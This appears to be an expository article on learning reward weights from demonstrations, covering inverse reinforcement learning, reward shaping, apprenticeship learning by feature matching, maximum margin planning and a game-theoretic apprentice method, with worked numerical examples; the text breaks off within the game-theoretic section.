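# Learning Reward Weights from Imperfect Behaviour and Flawed Rewards: Apprenticeship Learning, Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reward Design

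## Rewards, features and the ambiguity of behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical score. Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that assigns this score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour, usually a person's, and looks for a reward function that would account for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and the first algorithms followed in 2000. Many later methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable properties of the situation, so that only the weights are unknown. In driving, for example, these properties might be speed and distance to the next car, and the learner has to find how much the driver values one relative to the other.

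Behaviour is weak evidence for those weights, even when the person behaves perfectly. People also make mistakes, both when they demonstrate a task and when they write its reward by hand.

### Value as weights times features

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines one by a finite set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of landing in each state after a given action in a given state), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on that an agent passes through when following a policy is called a trajectory. A reward at step t is multiplied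 by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

A feature is a measurable property of a state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng's driving examples are whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Stack the k features of a state into a list φ(s), take a list w of k reward weights, and the linear reward is

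R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, every reward lies between −1 and 1. The weights are constants, so they come out of the average, and one line gives the fact on which the whole subject rests:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The list μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations. The same sum along a single trajectory, without averaging, gives that trajectory's feature counts. Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are, so a learner may be able to perform well without finding w.

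In an invented example, a delivery robot can cut across a lawn, spending steps 1 and 2 on grass and reaching the door at step 3, or keep to the paving and reach the door at step 5. The run ends at the door. With γ = 0.9, the lawn route has discounted counts of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for grass and 0.729 for the door. The paved route has counts of 0 for grass and 0.590 for the door. If the door has a weight of 0.7 and grass a weight of −0.3, the lawn route is worth about −0.003 and the paved route about 0.413.

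### Why infer a reward at all

Reward weights can be hard to specify by hand, even for someone who performs the task well. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but do not believe they could specify a reward function for "driving well". A driver balances following distance, distance from the kerb, pedestrians, speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, without knowing the weight given to each. The reward may be easy to describe in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but an algorithm needs a function of positions and speeds. They report, from their own work with robots and from talks with engineers in industry, that in practice people adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right.

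*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives an example of tuning a reward by hand. When one car has to merge into traffic, a designer might give a car already in that traffic +1 for actions that reduce the difference in speed between the two and −1 for actions that increase it. This rule captures one part of a safe merge but omits the gaps in front and behind, so the designer has to keep tuning the reward.

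The other obvious approach is to copy the demonstrator's actions directly, which works for some tasks. On a motorway, however, the pattern of traffic differs every time, so replaying a recorded path would fail. Arora and Doshi add that even a small change in the environment, such as noisier controls, can make a copied policy useless while the reward still describes the task. In their best-known example, IRL extracted a reward over 24 features from an expert pilot's flying, and a remote-controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from that reward.

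### Many rewards for one policy

The first formal treatment is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It begins with the easiest version of the problem, in which the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, and the policy is optimal. Label the actions so that the policy takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ the table for some other action a, and R the column of rewards, one per state. The value V of each state under the policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no switch to another action improves matters in any state. The derivation in Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from this requirement: the state's own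 reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels, and what remains is P₁V ≥ PₐV. Putting in the expression for V yields Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every other action a.

This is a list of linear inequalities in R, and R = 0 satisfies all of them, since it turns each one into 0 ≥ 0. With zero reward everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Any constant reward also satisfies the inequalities, as does any positive multiple of a solution or the sum of two solutions. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the paper, explains that this hardly helps because rewards arbitrarily close to zero are still allowed.

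The delivery robot example shows the ambiguity that remains. Suppose a person walks in the robot's place and keeps to the paving. Her choice is optimal whenever the penalty for a step on grass exceeds about 0.081 times the value of reaching the door, so an observer cannot tell from one walk whether she dislikes grass slightly or strongly. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives the same kind of region of weights for a small grid of white and shaded cells with γ = 0.9. The policy in that example is optimal if and only if neither weight is positive and the penalty for a shaded cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one, so ratios of 3 and 300 both fit.

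Ng and Russell's way out was to choose. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they take the one that maximises

Σ over states of (value of action 1 − value of the next best action) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

with every |R(s)| capped at some limit. The first term favours rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals clearly. Without the cap, one could inflate it for ever by multiplying R. The second term favours small rewards and tends to leave only a few states with any reward at all. Both terms suit linear programming, a standard and fast kind of optimisation. The coefficient λ has a threshold: above it the answer collapses to zero, and Vaidyanath's review accordingly recommends a value just below.

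For large or infinite state spaces, Ng and Russell switch to the linear reward w·φ(s) and check the inequalities on a sample of states. Since no choice of weights may satisfy all of them, violations are allowed but count double. Their third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. It starts with a random policy, finds weights under which the demonstrator does better than that policy, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies the demonstrator must outperform, and repeats. Abbeel and Ng developed their 2004 feature-matching method from this algorithm.

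These rules for choosing are sensible, but a person's behaviour does not imply that her rewards are sparse or that her second-best option was much worse. The difficulty persists in recent work. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) has to rule out the zero reward, which it does by maximising the gap between the expert and a policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed.

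The assumption of optimality also causes trouble when behaviour is inconsistent. If the walker crosses the lawn on Monday and takes the paving on Tuesday, for no particular reason, both walks are optimal under a single reward only if the grass penalty makes the two routes exactly equally good, or if all the weights are zero. Taken literally, such inconsistency pushes the method towards the answers that Ng and Russell wanted to avoid. They listed suboptimal behaviour among the important open problems, as Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

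### Shaping: different rewards, same behaviour

A second source of ambiguity comes from a paper written a year earlier for a different purpose. Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle on a short chain of states. Each step earns −1, except the last step, into the goal, which earns 100. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total, and the bicycle earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had found the same problem in a more detailed bicycle simulation in 1998. They rewarded progress towards the goal and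 did not punish retreat, and their agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory the payments cancel in pairs: the γΦ(s₁) from the first step meets −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's value from a given start shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was. In Klassen's chain, potentials that rise by 3 per state turn a step back into a loss of 4. Forward and back then costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from adding such terms and rescaling the reward by a positive linear transformation, any change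 to the reward can alter the optimal policy, unless one assumes something more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

This invariance helps the engineer but makes it harder for an observer to infer the reward. If R explains a person's behaviour, R + F explains it equally well, whatever potential F is built from. The cancellation does not depend on the transition probabilities, so watching her in a second environment with the same states and discounting would not distinguish the two rewards. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features removes much of this ambiguity, because most shaping terms are not weighted sums of those features, but some are. For example, "metres of progress this step" is a natural feature, and without discounting it is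 a difference of potentials. If every trajectory ends at the goal, the feature's total is the same on all of them, so behaviour cannot reveal its weight.

Arora and Doshi point out that comparing a learned reward with the true reward number by number reveals little about its quality. Two quite different reward functions can produce the same policy, and two that differ in only a few places can produce very different ones. It makes more sense to compare the behaviour that the learned and true rewards lead to.

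### A rule for imperfect choice

To learn from people who err, a method needs some account of how they err. The common one comes from mathematical psychology. Under the choice axiom that Duncan Luce published in 1959, the probability of picking an option is its desirability divided by the summed desirability of all the options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the steps from there to robotics: let desirability be the exponential of reward, and let the options be whole trajectories. With a rationality coefficient β added, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

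P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′)),

where R(ξ) is the total reward along ξ and the sum runs over all available trajectories. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best.

With two options, A and B, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

When two options differ in reward by 1, the better one has a probability of about 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and over 99% at β = 5. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rate chess players in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is named after them.

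Noise of this kind helps an observer infer the reward. Under the zero reward, the walker would take each route equally often, so an observer who sees her on the paving nine days in ten can reject it. How often she lapses also shows how much she minds the grass, which perfect behaviour could not show. One ambiguity remains because the formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so a careful person with weak preferences can make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones.

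The Boltzmann rule assumes that people follow Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. People may not choose this way. Bobu and colleagues tested a consequence of the axiom on 80 people recruited online. The control group chose between equally short routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and went left 47.5% of the time. A second group saw the same two routes plus two near-copies of the right-hand one. Because the Boltzmann rule counts each near-copy as a separate option, it predicts that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which discounts a trajectory for having many similar neighbours, predicted 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction and did not differ significantly from theirs, though with 37 people in the second group this is a modest test. Robot trajectories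 nearly always have close neighbours, so the problem also arises outside contrived sets of options.

A deeper limit is that the rule allows only for random mistakes, and assumes that the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a derivation in which the rule is the most spread-out distribution for someone whose choices are, on average, within some slack of the best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the rule models an inability to optimise the true reward and does not by itself describe learning or exploration. For example, a walker who has never heard of the paved route will cross the lawn every day, and an observer who applies the rule will conclude, with growing confidence, that she does not mind grass.

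### Where the mistake sits

Mistakes enter this line of work at two points that call for different remedies, and one of them is the demonstration. Abbeel and Ng assume an expert who is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to optimise a reward. Her demonstration is suboptimal when it falls short of the best she could do by her own true reward. More demonstrations average out her slips if they are random, but only reinforce the wrong conclusion if they are systematic.

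The other is the written reward, a proxy that the robot optimises and that differs from the true reward the designer has in mind. Randløv and Alstrøm's circling agent made no error by the reward it had, and further training would only have made it circle better. Yet the bonus for progress was informative, because a designer would only write it if they wanted the bicycle to get somewhere. Inverse reward design, from 2017, builds on this idea by applying the same exponential rule to reward functions instead of routes. Under this rule, a designer is more likely to write a reward function that produces behaviour with a higher true reward in the environment they had in mind.

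## 2004: Matching an expert's feature counts

Ng and Russell looked for the reward behind a person's behaviour and found that too many rewards could explain it. Four years later Abbeel and Ng instead sought a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under her true reward, and they called this apprenticeship learning. Because policies with equal feature expectations have equal value, the learner doesn't have to find the reward. It only has to match the demonstrator's k feature averages, which it can estimate by watching her.

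The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the method. In its example of inverse reinforcement learning, a robot has to cross a city quickly. It looks for routes with features similar to those of an expert's routes, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, instead of copying the expert's turns.

### Why a close match is enough

An exact match is usually out of reach, since the learner sees only a limited number of demonstrations. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations (the E stands for "expert", the older word), and suppose that a policy π comes within a distance ε of them. For any weights w, the difference in value is

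|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which w·v never exceeds the length of w times the length of v. The second holds because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the length of w is also at most 1.

This is a worst case over all possible weights, and the real loss is often much smaller. The delivery robot's lawn and paved routes have feature counts about 1.72 apart, but their values differ by only 0.42 with the weights used earlier.

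### Two algorithms

Abbeel and Ng's procedure alternates between guessing a reward and finding the best policy for it. It needs a model or simulator of the environment, and a reinforcement learning routine that returns an optimal policy for any reward. The max-margin version has five steps:

1. Choose any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every earlier policy j.
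3. Stop if t ≤ ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute the feature expectations of this policy, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 resembles Ng and Russell's third algorithm, but the limit on Euclidean length turns the linear program into a quadratic one. A support vector machine solves the same problem to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the demonstrator's point is on one side and all the learner's points are on the other. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, accordingly treats the "reward" as a classifier that separates the human's behaviour from everything the learner has tried. The classifier can do this without resembling the true reward. The learner then searches for a policy that the classifier would label as human.

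When the margin falls to ε, no weights remain under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by more than ε. This includes the true weights, so at least one policy on the list performs within ε of her or better, but the algorithm does not identify which one. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test the policies and pick an acceptable one, and show that the designer never has to examine more than k + 1 of them. Alternatively, a second quadratic program finds the blend of policies whose feature expectations lie closest to μ_E.

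The projection version replaces the quadratic program in step 2 with a little arithmetic. It keeps a single running point μ̄, which holds the feature expectations of a blend of the policies found so far. The weights are simply the arrow from this point to the demonstrator's, w = μ_E − μ̄. Once the learner has the best policy for these weights, with feature expectations μ_new, it draws a line from μ̄ to μ_new and moves μ̄ to the point on that line nearest to μ_E:

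α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄).

The fraction α is the new policy's share of the blend, and every earlier share is multiplied by 1 − α. The loop ends when μ̄ is within ε of μ_E.

### The projection method by hand

In an invented example, a hospital robot carries supplies, and the two features are deliveries to the east wing and to the west wing. The robot has three policies. P always delivers east and has feature expectations (1, 0), Q always delivers west and has (0, 1), and O stays in its dock and has (0, 0). The demonstrator goes east on half the days and west on the other half, so the demonstrator's feature expectations are μ_E = (0.5, 0.5).

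We start from O, so μ̄ = (0, 0) and the distance to the demonstrator is √0.5 ≈ 0.707. The weights are w = (0.5, 0.5), which give P and Q a score of 0.5 each and O a score of 0. We break the tie by choosing P. The line from O to P lies along the horizontal axis, and its midpoint is the point nearest the demonstrator, so α = 0.5 and μ̄ = (0.5, 0). The blend is now half O and half P, and it is 0.5 from the demonstrator.

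The new weights are (0, 0.5), and Q is the best policy for them. The step from μ̄ to Q is (−0.5, 1), so α = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and μ̄ moves to (0.3, 0.4). The shares are 0.3 for O, 0.3 for P and 0.4 for Q, and the distance has fallen to √0.05 ≈ 0.224.

Progress then slows, and the next two rounds reduce the distance only to 0.186 and then 0.163. The cause is O, because a robot in its dock contributes nothing to the match, yet O's share can shrink only a little each time another policy is added. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) showed that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe optimisation algorithm from 1956, and they adopted a remedy from the literature on that algorithm. This "away step" moves μ̄ away from the policy that most worsens the match. Applied at (0.3, 0.4), it cuts O's share from 0.3 to 0.02 and the distance from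 0.224 to 0.1 in a single round.

The max-margin method finishes this example sooner. It also finds P and then Q, but it considers all blends of the policies on its list, and the point halfway between P and Q is exactly (0.5, 0.5).

The weights are a poor guide to what the demonstrator wants, because each round's weights measure only how far the current blend's feature counts fall short of hers. In the first four rounds of the projection method, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.1) and about (0.09, 0.16). If the second pair were her reward, she would put no value on the east wing.

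### Mixed policies

The blend P-and-Q is a mixed policy. At the start of each run, the robot picks one of the blend's policies at random, with probability equal to that policy's share, and follows it until the run ends. Because feature expectations are averages over runs, the blend's feature expectations are the average of its policies' feature expectations, weighted by their shares.

A mixture of policies can match the demonstrator on average without resembling her on any one occasion. If she spends half of every drive in the left lane and half in the right, a learner that picks a lane with equal probability each morning and keeps to it all day has the same average lane feature counts. The difference matters if she cares about something that happens during lane changes and the feature list omits it.

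*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to convert any mixture of policies into a single policy that depends only on the current state. In each state, the new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to how often the member policies take it there, discounted over time and weighted by each policy's share of the mixture. The new policy has the same value as the mixture under every reward.

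Feature matching can also allow several mixtures that fit equally well. If the hospital robot had a fourth policy that served both wings, (1, 1), then using it half the time and staying in the dock the other half would also match the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing between such mixtures. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supplied one in 2008, using the principle of maximum entropy.

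### How many rounds, how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most a number of rounds of the order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ).

For a fixed accuracy and discount factor, this grows like k log k in the number of features. The proof bounds how much the gap shrinks in one round. The new policy is the best one for the weights μ_E − μ̄, so it scores at least as well on them as the demonstrator does. The point given by its feature counts is therefore at least as far from μ̄ as μ_E is, measured in the direction of μ_E. It may also lie off to one side, but by no more than D = √k/(1 − γ), the greatest possible distance between two policies' feature counts. If μ̄ is a distance t from μ_E, the line from μ̄ to the new point passes within t·D/√(D² + t²) of μ_E. The gap shrinks in every round, but by less and less as t becomes small, which is the slowdown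 in the hospital example.

Their other theorem concerns the number of demonstrations m. To come within ε of the demonstrator's value with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a huge environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same features. The formula for m is very cautious, however. With 64 features, an average error of 0.1 per step and a 5% risk of failure, it asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's own experiment with 64 features, a few were enough.

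Later work has tightened the bound on rounds and relaxed its assumptions. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor. They also proved that with away steps the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), although the constant depends on the geometry of the problem and can be large. In their tests on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, the version with away steps came closer to the expert in the same number of rounds.

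Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, analysed what happens when the reinforcement learning routine returns only a nearly optimal policy. Their bound on the number of rounds has ε² − ε_RL in the denominator, where ε_RL is the routine's error, so it holds only if that error is smaller than ε². Matching the demonstrator to within 0.1 therefore requires each policy along the way to be within 0.01 of optimal. For S states and A actions, the computation per round grows with √k + S√A in their quantum version, compared with k + SA in the classical one. But the quantum version's computation rises much faster as the permitted error shrinks, growing with 1/ε²⁴ rather than 1/ε⁶, before a further factor in both.

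All these guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If it also has a part r(s) that the features cannot express, Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest value of |r(s)|. This part can add or subtract at most max|r|/(1 − γ) over a whole run for either the learner or the demonstrator, so it can separate their totals by at most twice that amount. With γ = 0.99, a leftover of 0.01 per step can reduce the learner's total reward by up to 2 relative to the demonstrator's, where the best possible total is 100. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, which is accurate when the omission is small. But if the hospital demonstrator also avoids a corridor where patients sleep, and no feature records this, the robot can match her deliveries perfectly and still wake the patients every night.

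### A grid with 64 regions

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of 16 by 16. The agent could move in four directions, and each move had a 30% chance of sending it in a random direction instead. Each region had its own feature and a 10% chance of having a reward, so most regions had no reward. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

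When the learner knew the expert's feature expectations exactly, the two algorithms converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, with the projection method slightly ahead. Abbeel and Ng also tested how many demonstrations the learner needed when it had to estimate those expectations, and compared their method with three simpler ones that copy actions. One repeated whatever the expert had done in a given cell and moved at random in cells that did not appear in the demonstrations. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose each action as often as the expert did.

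Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The region-based rules never performed as well, because a single rule for all 256 cells in a region is too crude. Specifying in advance which regions had any reward further reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

The test favoured the method in two ways. Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned, but picking that policy requires the true reward, which a real user would not have. The expert was also optimal, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when the expert makes mistakes.

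### Five ways to drive

In the second experiment, one author demonstrated five driving styles in a simulated car, which moved along a motorway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm learned each style from a single two-minute demonstration, recorded ten times a second.

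The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drove off the road and came back to hit them. The last driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars.

The table shows the percentage of time that the demonstrator and the learned policy spent in each situation, and the weight the algorithm put on collisions.

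| Style | Collision: shown / learned | Middle lane: shown / learned | Right lane: shown / learned | Off road, right: shown / learned | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 | −0.106 |
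| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.009 |

The learned policies clearly reproduce the styles, and the weights mostly make sense. The collision weight is negative for the two nice drivers, positive for the two nasty ones, and close to zero for the middle-lane driver, who was supposed to be indifferent to collisions. The match is looser in places, such as the middle lane, where the nasty driver spent 47% of the time and the learned policy only 32%.

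Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds in each case and then chose one policy "by inspection". The theorem bounds the distance between the demonstrator and the best mixture of policies, so a single policy may lie further away. Abbeel and Ng also had no true reward to score the policies with, so the evidence is the table and their judgement that the driving looked right.

### Copying a bad expert

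The nasty driver shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. The learned policy was in collision 13% of the time because the demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time. These collisions were intended, but the algorithm would also have copied the collisions of a driver who was trying to be careful but drove badly.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the learner does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly", because matching her feature expectations keeps its value from rising far above hers as well as from falling far below. In the hospital, suppose that only deliveries to the east wing are worth anything, so the true weights are (1, 0), and that the demonstrator goes west on half the days out of habit. Her policy is worth 0.5. The robot finds P, which is worth 1, in the first round, but in later rounds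 it mixes P with other policies until the blend is also worth 0.5.

More demonstrations only improve the estimate of μ_E, which includes the expert's errors. The learner copies even random slips if the features capture them. If the expert drifts onto the verge 1% of the time, the learner aims to drift 1% of the time too. Arbital likewise concludes that the method never outperforms the expert and reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of her demonstration.

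Inspection partly solves this problem, because a designer who watched P, Q and O separately could choose P. But this works only if the designer can recognise good performance on sight, and the designer is then using their own judgement to do what the learned reward was supposed to do.

A demonstrator can also mislead the learner by being better at something than the learner is. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. A star is then the surest sign of a human player, so the algorithm rewards stars, and an agent trained on that reward may score very few points even though it could have matched the human's score. With exact planning and only two features, points and stars, the closest mixture of policies would still keep the high score, and only the latest reward and the policy trained on it would be faulty. But the margin would never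 fall to ε, so the algorithm would never stop. Abbeel and Ng's proof excludes this case by assuming that some policy available to the learner can match what the demonstrator does.

The method does not distinguish what a demonstrator values from what she merely does. To do better than her, a learner needs other information about what is good. Syed and Schapire address this by telling the learner in advance whether each feature is desirable or undesirable, which gives a one-sided guarantee.

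## 2006 to 2010: Margins, games and imperfect experts

Feature matching often gives the robot a random mixture of policies, and it copies the demonstrator's failings along with her skill. Over the next few years, researchers changed the learner's goal. One group wanted weights that make the demonstrated route the best on the map, so that an ordinary planner would choose it. Syed and Schapire wanted a policy at least as good as the demonstrator's under any plausible weights, and better where possible.

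### Maximum margin planning

An outdoor robot usually has one program that turns sensor readings into a map of features, such as slope and vegetation, and another that finds the lowest-cost route across a map of costs. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) used examples to learn how to convert features into costs. A person draws the route she wants on several maps, and the algorithm looks for a single set of weights that makes each drawn route the lowest-cost one on its map.

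The zero reward makes every route best, so Ratliff and colleagues ask for more. The demonstrated route must beat each rival by a margin, and the margin grows with the difference between the two. Write f(y) for the feature counts of a route y, yᵢ for the demonstrated route on map i, and Lᵢ(y) for the number of places that y visits and yᵢ does not. The condition is

w·f(yᵢ) ≥ w·f(y) + Lᵢ(y), for every route y.

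Perhaps no weights satisfy this on every map, so the algorithm allows violations at a price. It minimises

average over i of [ max over y of (w·f(y) + Lᵢ(y)) − w·f(yᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The bracketed term measures how far the strongest rival violates the condition, and it is zero when no rival does. The last term keeps the weights small, as Ng and Russell's cap did, so that scaling them up cannot turn a slight lead into a large one.

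This function has corners, so Ratliff and colleagues use the subgradient method, a version of gradient descent that tolerates them. In each round, the algorithm gives every place off the demonstrated route a bonus equal to its share of Lᵢ, runs the planner to find the best route y* with the bonuses in place, and updates the weights:

w ← w − α( f(y*) − f(yᵢ) + λw ), averaged over the maps.

The method lowers a feature's weight if the planned route has more of it than the demonstrated one, and raises the weight if it has less. During training, the bonuses favour the other routes, so if the demonstrated route still scores highest, its lead grows when they are removed. Each round needs only a run of a fast route planner such as A*, so the method works on maps too large for a quadratic program.

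In the delivery robot example with grass as the only feature, the lawn route crosses two cells of grass and the paved route crosses none. The person demonstrates the paved route. The lawn route visits two places that the demonstrated route does not, so it gets a bonus of 2. The weight on grass starts at 0, and with α = 0.1 and ignoring λ, each update lowers it by 0.2. After five updates the weight is −1, the paved route's reward is higher by the required 2, and the updates stop.

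In one test, Ratliff and colleagues drew a single route along a road on a satellite image, and the planner kept to roads in a part of the image not used for training. When they drew the route through trees instead, the planner kept to the trees. In a second test, which used laser readings from a helicopter, the learned routes mostly followed roads and avoided buildings and grass. A classifier that predicted the robot's next move was right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor routes. Costs learned from regions a trainer labelled by hand also led to worse planning.

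### When no weights fit

The method can fail when no reward makes a demonstration best. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, give the example of a person who draws a wide arc around an obstacle over uniform ground. If every step has a positive cost, a tighter arc has a lower total cost, so no cost function makes the person's route best. That route covers more of this ground than the planned one, so each update lowers the ground's cost. One wide arc over grass can lower the cost of grass so much that the planner also crosses it on a map where the person carefully avoided it. They report that small versions of this problem are common, because people often draw routes a few per cent longer than necessary.

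They offer two remedies. The first compares the proportions of each kind of ground in the two routes instead of the totals, so extra length over the same ground has no effect. The second uses the lowest-cost route inside a corridor around the person's route as its target, which smooths out her small errors. Both reduced the error on new routes in tests with aerial and satellite data, as long as the corridor was not too wide. However, the corridor makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so the algorithm can settle on a poor answer.

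Inconsistent demonstrations can still lead to the zero reward, as they could for Ng and Russell. Suppose the walker takes the paving on one day and the lawn on the next, and let w be the weight on grass. The bracket is 2 + 2w for the first day and 4 − 2w for the second, because the paved route visits four places that the lawn route misses. The sum is 6 for every w between −1 and 2, so the λ term determines the answer, which is w = 0. If she keeps to the paving on nine days in ten, the best weight is −1 (for small λ), the same as if she had never lapsed. This is useful when her lapses are meaningless, but it discards the information in their frequency, which the maximum-entropy model of 2008 keeps.

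Maximum margin planning tolerates some mistakes, but it still trains the planner to match the demonstrator's route, even if that route was poor. Ratliff and colleagues also let a designer restrict the weights directly, for example by requiring one kind of ground to cost at least twice as much as another. Syed and Schapire's method relies on weaker prior knowledge, the sign of each weight.

### The apprentice's game

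Syed and Schapire define each feature so that more of it is never bad. "Collision", for example, becomes "no collision". The true weights are then non-negative, and one can scale them to add up to 1. The learner plays a game against an imaginary adversary. The apprentice picks a mixed policy ψ, the adversary picks any weights w that meet these two conditions, and the apprentice receives its gain over the expert. The value of the game is

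v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the apprentice gains least, so v* is the largest gain the apprentice can guarantee on every feature at once.

The game's value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the adversary moves first. The apprentice can then respond to the adversary's chosen reward with an optimal policy for that reward, which does at least as well as the expert.

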